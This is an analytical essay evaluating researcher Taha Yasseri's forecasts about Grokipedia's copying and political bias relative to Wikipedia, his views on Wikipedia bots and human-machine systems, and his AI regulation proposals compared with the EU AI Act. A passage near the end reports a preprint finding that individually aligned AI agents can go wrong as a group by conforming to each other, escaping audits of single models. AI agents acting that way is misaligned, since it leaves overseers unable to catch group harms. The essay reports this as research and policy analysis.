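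Yasseri expected an AI encyclopedia to keep Wikipedia's biases but make them less visible. Developers train models like Grok on the internet, including Wikipedia. In a test he cited, four leading models answered 2,500 political questions, and Grok was the most neutral but still left of centre. If Grokipedia relied on the same data and algorithms, he could not see how it would avoid the biases Musk complained of, and he thought it would be the same "at best".

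Yasseri thought the deeper difference between Wikipedia and Grokipedia might be commercial. A non-profit foundation runs Wikipedia, and most of its volunteers contribute for the public benefit, whereas xAI is a business. When X began selling the blue check mark, he wrote, credibility became a commodity. If companies similarly make money from knowledge, engagement and revenue could shape what an encyclopedia contains.

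The forecast's weak point is its assumption that the same data will produce the same bias. After training a model, a company also decides what to tell it to write and which sources to give it, and these choices can bias the articles too.

### How much Grokipedia copied

Yasseri then tested the forecast with Saeedeh Mohammadi, a doctoral student at his research centre. In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025), they started from the 20,000 most-edited articles on English Wikipedia. They downloaded the Wikipedia and Grokipedia versions in November 2025 and kept the 17,790 pairs in which both had at least 500 words. They used eight measures to compare each pair's vocabulary, phrases, meaning and style, then combined the measures into one score using principal components analysis.

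The scores formed two clusters. In the journal version, *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), 34% of pairs fell in the highly similar group and 66% in the divergent one. The table gives the averages.

| | Similar pairs: Wikipedia | Similar pairs: Grokipedia | Divergent pairs: Wikipedia | Divergent pairs: Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 5,062 | 5,125 | 6,915 | 8,983 |
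| US school grade needed to read it | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 16.9 |
| References per 1,000 words | 34 | 21 | 35 | 21 |

Mohammadi and Yasseri attribute the differences between Grokipedia and Wikipedia mainly to the Grokipedia articles that diverge from Wikipedia's. This is right for length and difficulty, but references are just as sparse in the articles that closely follow Wikipedia, so rewriting can't explain the shortage of references. The preprint also describes Grokipedia's articles as "several times longer", but by its own averages they are 22% longer (7,662 words against 6,280).

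Triedman and Mantzarlis, at Cornell Tech, compared 883,858 Grokipedia articles, almost the whole site, with Wikipedia in the days after the launch. The articles that credited Wikipedia had an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals, on a measure where 1 means identical, and the rest averaged 0.77. Grokipedia also cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia. This is compatible with the table, which counts sources per word, because they counted total sources and Grokipedia's articles are far longer than Wikipedia's across the whole site. The most-edited articles are already long on Wikipedia, so Grok had less room to expand them.

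### Which way the bias moved

Yasseri and Mohammadi measured each article's political leaning by scoring the news outlets it links to from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and averaging the scores, counting an outlet once for every link. The bias shift is Grokipedia's average minus Wikipedia's. For example, if a Wikipedia article has four links to outlets scored −0.4, its average is −0.4. If Grokipedia's version replaces one of those links with a link to an outlet scored 0.4, its average is −0.2. The shift is 0.2 to the right, although the article still leans left.

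The study found almost no political shift in the news sources cited by Grokipedia articles that were close to Wikipedia's. Articles that differed more shifted right on average, though many shifted left, and their most-cited news sources were still mostly left-leaning. The strongest rightward shifts were in religion, history, and literature and art. The measure covers only news outlets and rates each outlet as a whole, so it can't show whether an article is accurate or how it uses a source.

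Trinity College Dublin's press release *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) called the shift in those subjects "consistent", which hides how much individual articles varied. It also described the study as the largest academic analysis of Grokipedia since its launch, but Triedman and Mantzarlis had covered about 50 times as many articles six months earlier.

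Triedman and Mantzarlis looked at the reliability of sources instead of their politics. They found that 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cite at least one site that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's articles. Among Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics, the share was 21.7%. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Using Wikipedia's own blacklist favours Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial data service. However, ratings compiled by outside researchers gave a similar result, with high-quality sites making up 27.4% of citations on Wikipedia and 21.3% on Grokipedia.

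Later studies looked at the text itself. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four language models to rate articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Even Grok rated Grokipedia as slightly less neutral. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia's were more favourable to those from parties that support LGBT equality. Nobody has yet checked these ratings against human judgement. In Koch and Posztos's data, 89% of Republicans' biographies were further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, while Democrats' biographies differed little on average between the two sites.

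Yasseri's forecast held up well on quality. Grokipedia copied much of Wikipedia, used weaker sources and was no more neutral than Wikipedia on politicians. However, the words "at best" made the forecast easy to satisfy, since almost any failing would count in its favour. His reasoning held up less well. It implied that Grokipedia would inherit Wikipedia's bias, but the sources shifted to the political right in the articles that Grok rewrote most heavily.

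Yasseri and Mohammadi suggested in the preprint that, because the shift is concentrated in contested subjects, it may be a deliberate decision by Grokipedia's creators. They could not test this because xAI has not published its instructions to the model. The journal version omits the suggestion. Koch and Posztos tested a narrower idea, that Grokipedia favours politicians Musk has paid to support. Biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without its money. The difference is not statistically significant. None of this tests Yasseri's commercial argument that the pursuit of revenue affects the articles.

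### Who can correct it?

Events have supported Yasseri most clearly on the correction of errors. At first, Grokipedia articles adapted from Wikipedia had a public log of Grok's changes, and readers could suggest corrections through a form. Grok reviewed them, usually within minutes, according to ThePrint. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) then revealed that this process had stopped. PPC Land (2026) reported that, by August, no article had changed since 24 April and 13,002 suggestions from readers were waiting. On Wikipedia, readers can usually correct errors directly, and no single company can stop all editing by neglecting a queue.

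### What he would let AI do on Wikipedia

In the October essay, Yasseri welcomed AI tools that help Wikipedia detect vandalism, suggest citations, find inconsistencies and carry knowledge from one language edition to another. One such tool, ORES, has used machine learning to flag doubtful edits for human editors since 2015, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*.

In *Wikipedia at the Crossroads*, a blog post from May 2025, Yasseri (2025) went further and said he would also let AI help to write and proofread articles, guide newcomers and support discussions between editors. AI would take over repetitive work, while people would supply nuance, context and ethical judgement. He worried that volunteers might edit less or feel displaced. King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025) reports no fall in page views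 across 12 languages after ChatGPT appeared, only slower growth where people could use it. Page views measure reading, so they don't show whether volunteers edited less.

In 2017 Yasseri expected more autonomous bots on Wikipedia to bring more surprises. This is compatible with his position in 2025, because the tools he welcomed then would mostly have little autonomy. An editor decides what to do with their suggestions. His view of Wikipedia's supervision changed more. In 2017 he blamed the bots' conflicts on a lack of central supervision, but in the May post he noted that many language editions already monitor simple bots and new users, and proposed extending this to edits made with language models. Neither the post nor the October essay mentions his earlier concern that programs that work well separately can cause trouble together.

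The post does give a good reason for monitoring. If three editors in a dispute each paste in an argument from the same model, the others may see three people agreeing, which is the illusion of consensus in its original sense. This is hard to detect because an editor can use a chatbot without telling anyone, whereas a Wikipedia bot normally has its own labelled account. English Wikipedia's guideline of March 2026, quoted in Dakota Free Press (2026), warns that some people write like language models and requires more than stylistic evidence for sanctions. It is also stricter than Yasseri's proposal, since it allows only humans to write articles, with an exception for translations from other language editions.

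## How he thinks AI should be regulated

Yasseri's talks on AI policy draw on a research programme that he, Tsvetkova and two other researchers set out in "A new sociology of humans and machines", a 2024 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In the article's preprint, *Human-machine social systems* (2024), they argue that people and machines form a single social system whose behaviour nobody can predict by studying only the people or only the machines.

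Machines change a group's results partly because they act differently from people, and partly because people treat them differently when they know they are dealing with machines. Machines can also change how people treat each other. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Shirado and colleagues (2023) in which pairs of people drove robotic vehicles by remote control and had to coordinate over many rounds. Automatic steering made the drivers less likely to return each other's concessions, and the effect lasted after the researchers switched it off.

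### Competition, coordination and cooperation

In competitive settings such as stock markets, algorithms find mispriced shares faster than people can, which usually makes prices more accurate. But many of them use the same public information and react in the same way. They worsened, but did not cause, the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. In simulations, pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without communicating with each other, and studies of petrol stations and online shops support this result.

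Suppose everyone in a network has to pick a different colour from their neighbours, and the group gets stuck at a point where no single change helps. A bot that sometimes picks at random can help the group out of this kind of coordination problem. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that slightly random bots in well-connected positions helped groups find a solution sooner, especially when solutions were hard to find. Bots trained on human behaviour adapted too slowly, which made groups worse at a similar task.

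Cooperation is harder to improve with bots that are openly identified. People cooperate less when they know their partner is a bot. A few bots that always cooperate can lead people to do the same, but mostly if people don't know they are bots, and groups with identifiable bots did no better than groups of people. This makes regulation difficult, because Tsvetkova and colleagues also consider covert bots more of a problem than open ones. One openly declared bot did increase cooperation by suggesting that cooperative players connect with each other and cut their ties to selfish ones.

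The 2024 article treats Wikipedia's governance of its bots as a success. The authors now accept that reverts between bots are mostly "routine productive maintenance work". When the anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG stopped working, other bots and human editors still dealt with the vandalism, though more slowly than usual.

### Diversity as a policy

Yasseri and his co-authors' main advice to regulators is to protect the diversity of machines, because systems with the same information, speed and goals can fail together. For example, ten trading algorithms might each misread 10% of news items. If they err independently, all ten will misread the same item once in ten billion items. If they are copies of one program, all ten will misread one item in ten. However, at least one of the ten independent algorithms will be wrong about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

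Diversity therefore replaces rare, widespread failures with frequent small ones. This is a good trade-off in a market, where other traders can absorb one trader's mistake, but less attractive on a road, where one bad car can kill somebody and all cars need to follow the same conventions. Tsvetkova and colleagues don't say how a regulator should measure diversity or how much to require. They do mention a more concrete option, processing trades in batches at slower intervals so that the fastest algorithms lose some of their advantage.

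They advise designers to train machines separately to deal with people and with other machines, since driverless cars trained only on human drivers may cause traffic jams when they meet each other. They also recommend negative feedback, which damps disturbances, and modular designs, which can keep a failure in one part from spreading.

### AI as a collaborator

Yasseri is more hopeful in an essay he wrote for The Conversation with his colleague Hao Cui. In the version on Trinity's website, *AI and Surgeons*, they imagine a city after a hurricane. Drones survey the damage, AI systems work out which neighbourhoods are most vulnerable, robots deliver supplies, and rescue teams use the results to decide where to go first. "AI is a collaborator, not a competitor," they write. The essay presents to general readers the argument of their 2024 paper, *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, that people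 and AI have complementary abilities and can together outperform either alone.

Yasseri's later review is less encouraging. In it, he and his colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI do better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. For example, if doctors get 80% of diagnoses right and an AI system gets 90%, a doctor using the system might get 85%. Combining people and AI helped with creating content but made decisions worse, and many of the essay's examples, including disaster response and diagnosis, involve decisions.

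### The measures he proposed in 2025

In his February essay about collective memory, Yasseri called for laws requiring developers of language models to document and audit the sources of their training data and ensure that it includes the perspectives of marginalised groups. Developers would also have to assess their models regularly for bias, publish transparency reports and give people a way to contest and correct false outputs.

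On 30 April he read a paper with a broader list to the Statistical and Social Inquiry Society of Ireland. In *The Human in the Machine*, Yasseri (2025) wants binding rules because organisations apply their voluntary ethics guidelines unevenly and nobody enforces them. A company can drop a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, but a regulator can penalise the company for breaking a law.

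He recommends audits, impact assessments and public registers alongside regulation. In an audit, somebody tests how a system behaves, for example by sending hiring software pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. An impact assessment, usually done before a system is in use, sets out whom the system might harm and how the organisation will prevent this. A public register lists which organisations use which systems, so that someone who is refused a benefit can find out whether software played a part. Yasseri argues for these tools on the grounds that they shift the burden of proof. An organisation has to show that its system is lawful and fair, so a person harmed by a decision doesn't have to prove the opposite without access to the system.

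He also wants governments to use their power as customers. A health service could refuse to buy diagnostic software unless the seller disclosed how it had tested the software on different groups of patients. This might not need a new law, and a seller that changes its product to win the contract may sell the better version to everyone. But a company that doesn't sell to governments could ignore the conditions.

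The last measure is a human in the loop, a person who can check, change or stop what an automated system does. Yasseri warns that such people may have "little actual authority" and that the arrangement can become "a checkbox for compliance". In the 2026 chapter, he and his co-authors give the example of an AI system that recommends how to divide up work. In one office, a manager decides whether to adopt each recommendation. In another, the same system's recommendations take effect automatically, and staff must justify any override. The system has much more power in the second office. Time matters too, though Yasseri doesn't discuss it. A reviewer with 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably approve most of them even with formal authority to reject them.

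In the paper, Yasseri doesn't say who should choose and pay the auditors, what access they should have or what penalties should follow a bad result. An auditor who depends on a company for future work has an incentive to be lenient.

### Does the EU AI Act already do this?

Yasseri wrote in February that "the current regulations, such as the EU AI act" don't meet his demands on language models. In the April paper he refers to the EU's "proposed AI Act" and cites a 2021 article about the draft, although the Act had been in force since August 2024. He knew this, because he had said in a March 2025 interview, The City's *Technology and Society*, that "we had the AI Act last year". The error matters because he presents audits, impact assessments and registers as additions to regulation, but the Act already contains versions of all three.

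The table compares his demands with the text of the Act. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. High-risk systems include those that employers use for hiring and banks use for credit scoring.

| His demand | What the AI Act contains |
|---|---|
| Documented training data | Developers of general-purpose models must keep records of their data for regulators and publish a summary (Article 53) |
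| Regular bias assessments | Makers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias (Article 10); there is no general duty to test language models regularly for it |
| A way to contest errors | People can complain to an authority (Article 85) and ask for an explanation of some high-risk decisions (Article 86), but can't demand that a developer correct a model's answer |
| Audits | Many makers of high-risk systems assess themselves (Article 43); the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models (Article 92) |
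| Impact assessments | Public bodies and some companies must assess the effects of high-risk systems on people's rights (Article 27) |
| Public registers | An EU database lists many high-risk systems, with a non-public section for areas such as policing (Articles 49 and 71) |
| Procurement conditions | Public bodies may not use a high-risk system that should be in the database but isn't (Article 26) |
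| A human in the loop | Overseers must be able to override or stop high-risk systems (Article 14) and have the training and authority to do so (Article 26) |

His February claim was therefore wrong about documentation and largely right about bias and errors. The duties on general-purpose models were already in the Act when he wrote, but they only began to apply in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict or withdraw these models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

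His demand for correction would be hard to write into law. EU data protection law already lets people ask a company to correct false information about them, but it doesn't cover a distorted account of a war. Correcting a model is also harder than correcting an encyclopedia, because the mistake isn't stored in a single entry that someone can edit. The developer would have to block certain answers, retrain the model or give it a better source to consult.

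Bias assessments have a similar problem. A tester could ask a model about a disputed event a thousand times and count how often each version of events appears, but would need to know how often each should appear. Yasseri doesn't suggest a standard for this.

Yasseri told The City that Ireland was "about as prepared as any other EU country", meaning not very prepared. Legal 500, a publisher of legal guides, said that the EU's AI Act applies directly in Ireland and that it expected the Irish parliament to pass a bill on AI regulation in July 2026. The bill uses the EU's definition of an AI system.

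### Fifty years without rules?

In the same interview, Yasseri compared AI with electricity, which he said "remained unregulated for nearly 50 years in the US" after companies first sold it, while people died and buildings burned down. He hoped safety rules for AI would come sooner.

Rules for electricity came sooner than he suggests. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station began supplying customers in Manhattan in 1882. Fire insurers were issuing rules for safe wiring by about the same time, and in 1884 New York State ordered electric wires in its largest cities underground. The first National Electrical Code appeared in 1897, and in 1907 Wisconsin and New York gave state commissions power over electricity companies. The Federal Power Act of 1935, passed 53 years after Pearl Street opened, comes closest to his figure, but it dealt with the interstate electricity trade, not with fires and shocks.

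Yasseri is right that protection often came late. Companies in New York left many wires overhead until after 1889, when a lineman died in front of a crowd in Manhattan. But the early rules also count against his other claim to The City that without a science of how AI behaves in society "we cannot regulate it". Insurers didn't wait for a complete science of electricity before paying for a laboratory, founded in 1894, that tested products for fire risk. The laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories, began decades before the federal law and is a good precedent for the outside oversight bodies he recommends.

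### Platforms and automated accounts

Most of these proposals concern AI in general. The April paper is mainly about workplaces, group decisions and the gender that designers give to digital assistants. Wikipedia's bots and online moderation appear only briefly, and none of the measures is specific to social bots. The 2024 article discusses bots on Twitter, citing estimates that they made up 9–15% of users, but its advice to policymakers doesn't cover what platforms should do about them.

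Tsvetkova has been more specific. In the European Research Council's *Bots, amplification and system-wide effects* (2025), a profile of her work, she supports interventions in the style of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under such rules, a platform would have to flag bots and fabricated posts or take them down, and disclose more about the workings of its systems. She doesn't want to ban automation altogether, but she points out that bots inflate the activity figures that platforms report to investors, so a platform can profit from leaving them alone.

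The Digital Services Act already applies several of the tools Yasseri favours to the largest platforms, but it imposes no general duty to label every bot. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their services, including manipulation by automated accounts, and pay for a yearly independent audit. Users can also appeal against moderation decisions.

Such a duty would also be hard to enforce. Tsvetkova and colleagues wrote in 2024 that detection is inherently limited, because covert bots overlap with hacked accounts and with accounts that people and software run together. Where labels do work, they change how people behave. Tsvetkova told the European Research Council that a compliment can motivate people when it comes from a person but sound patronising when it obviously comes from a bot. This change would be welcome if it led people to discount propaganda,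 but it could also lead them to ignore a useful bot.

### AI agents that deal with one another

In 2026 Yasseri's research moved towards AI agents, programs that use language models to act on their own. SOHAM's *February 2026 Newsletter* (2026), from the research centre he directs, describes a study of a social media platform where every user is an AI agent. Over a year of data, individual agents' behaviour was changeable, but agents of the same gender consistently tended to associate with each other. The researchers suggest that the agents picked up this pattern from human language.

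A second study put a single AI agent into small human teams playing a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot that the experimenter increases and divides equally. If four players have €10 each and the pot doubles, each ends up with €20 when everyone gives everything, but a player who keeps the €10 while the others give theirs ends up with €25. According to SOHAM, people's behaviour depended mainly on the norms among the human players, and whether the team thought the agent was a human or an AI made little difference. This suggests that people's tendency to cooperate less with bots may be weaker when there is only one bot in the group. The researchers think that teams with more AI members could behave differently.

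The October 2026 chapter raises a problem for regulators who test AI models one at a time. Yasseri and colleagues cite a preprint by De Marzo and colleagues (2026), which reports that individually well-aligned agents can go wrong as a group because they conform to each other. If this also happens outside the laboratory, a group could cause harm even if every agent in it had passed an audit. They caution that studies of AI agents alone can't show what will happen in groups that include people. They are less careful in the introduction, where they again use Wikipedia's bots as an example of "persistent conflicts" and leave out the point about routine maintenance.

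The chapter's recommendations are close to those of 2025. They are audits, institutional oversight, ways to contest decisions, clear accountability and continuous monitoring of a system's effects on society. Of these, only monitoring could catch a problem that appears when agents interact, and only after the agents were in use. The chapter doesn't propose testing groups of agents before release, although that would be an obvious step from Yasseri's research.

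### Hollywood and catastrophic risk

In his inaugural lecture on 1 April 2025, Yasseri complained that "Hollywood and short-sighted commercial interests" drive much of the public debate about AI. According to Trinity College Dublin's report of the lecture, this concerns him because he thinks public narratives eventually shape regulation. He told The City that Hollywood is many people's main source of information about AI.

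He offered no evidence for this in either place, and his own language can be as dramatic as a film's. In the interview he compared living with AI to landing on a new planet, and in 2017 he used killer robots to attract readers. The commercial half of his complaint is more relevant to policy, since companies can lobby for the rules they want. Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat*, about a 2026 paper on this subject, reports a more specific remedy: binding rules to prevent conflicts of interest when governments deal with industry.

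Yasseri says little about catastrophic risk. The 2024 article mentions fears of an uncontrollable general AI, then turns to the harm that many simple machines can do together. It argues that policymakers should see AI as "a multiplicity of machines and algorithms" instead of a single existential threat. In April 2025 he wrote that the question was whether people would keep the capacity to shape technology, not whether machines would surpass them.

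The larger danger may still be serious, and the two views are compatible. If thousands of companies ran copies of one very capable model, all those machines could share the same fault. By the article's reasoning about diversity, that would be more dangerous than a mixture of different systems.

### Independence from Workday

When asked in March 2025 about Workday, which funded his chair, Yasseri told The City that the company had donated money to the universities and that "there is nothing beyond that". He added that he and Workday shared a vision and that their informal conversations would benefit both. Workday has a direct interest in his subject because it sells software for managing staff. Its policy expert Chandler Morse discussed how to regulate AI at work in the ThinkBusiness podcast *Chandler Morse*.

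The best evidence for his independence is the April paper, which criticises software that hires, monitors and dismisses people. He even asks whether the software vendor, the data scientist or the employer is responsible when such a system does harm. Workday was facing that question in court. In 2024 a federal judge in California had allowed a lawsuit to proceed against the company itself, brought by a job applicant who said its screening software discriminated against him. Workday denies this. Yasseri doesn't mention the case, and the paper mentions Workday only in a footnote thanking it for financial support.

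The relationship has since become more visible. In September 2026 his centre published a study of AI in Irish workplaces, commissioned by Technology Ireland DIGITAL Skillnet, an industry training network. Trinity College Dublin's *AI is reshaping workplace, not replacing jobs, new research finds* (2026) reports that the study was launched at Workday's Dublin headquarters and quotes a Workday vice president praising it. The release says that AI is changing work in Ireland "for the better", but the survey figures it lists mostly measure how much workers use AI and how confident they feel. Only 41.5% of workers thought AI could not replace significant parts of their job.

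"Nothing beyond that" no longer describes the relationship well, though the launch venue is not evidence that Workday influenced the findings. Readers would have more information if the universities published the terms of the donation.
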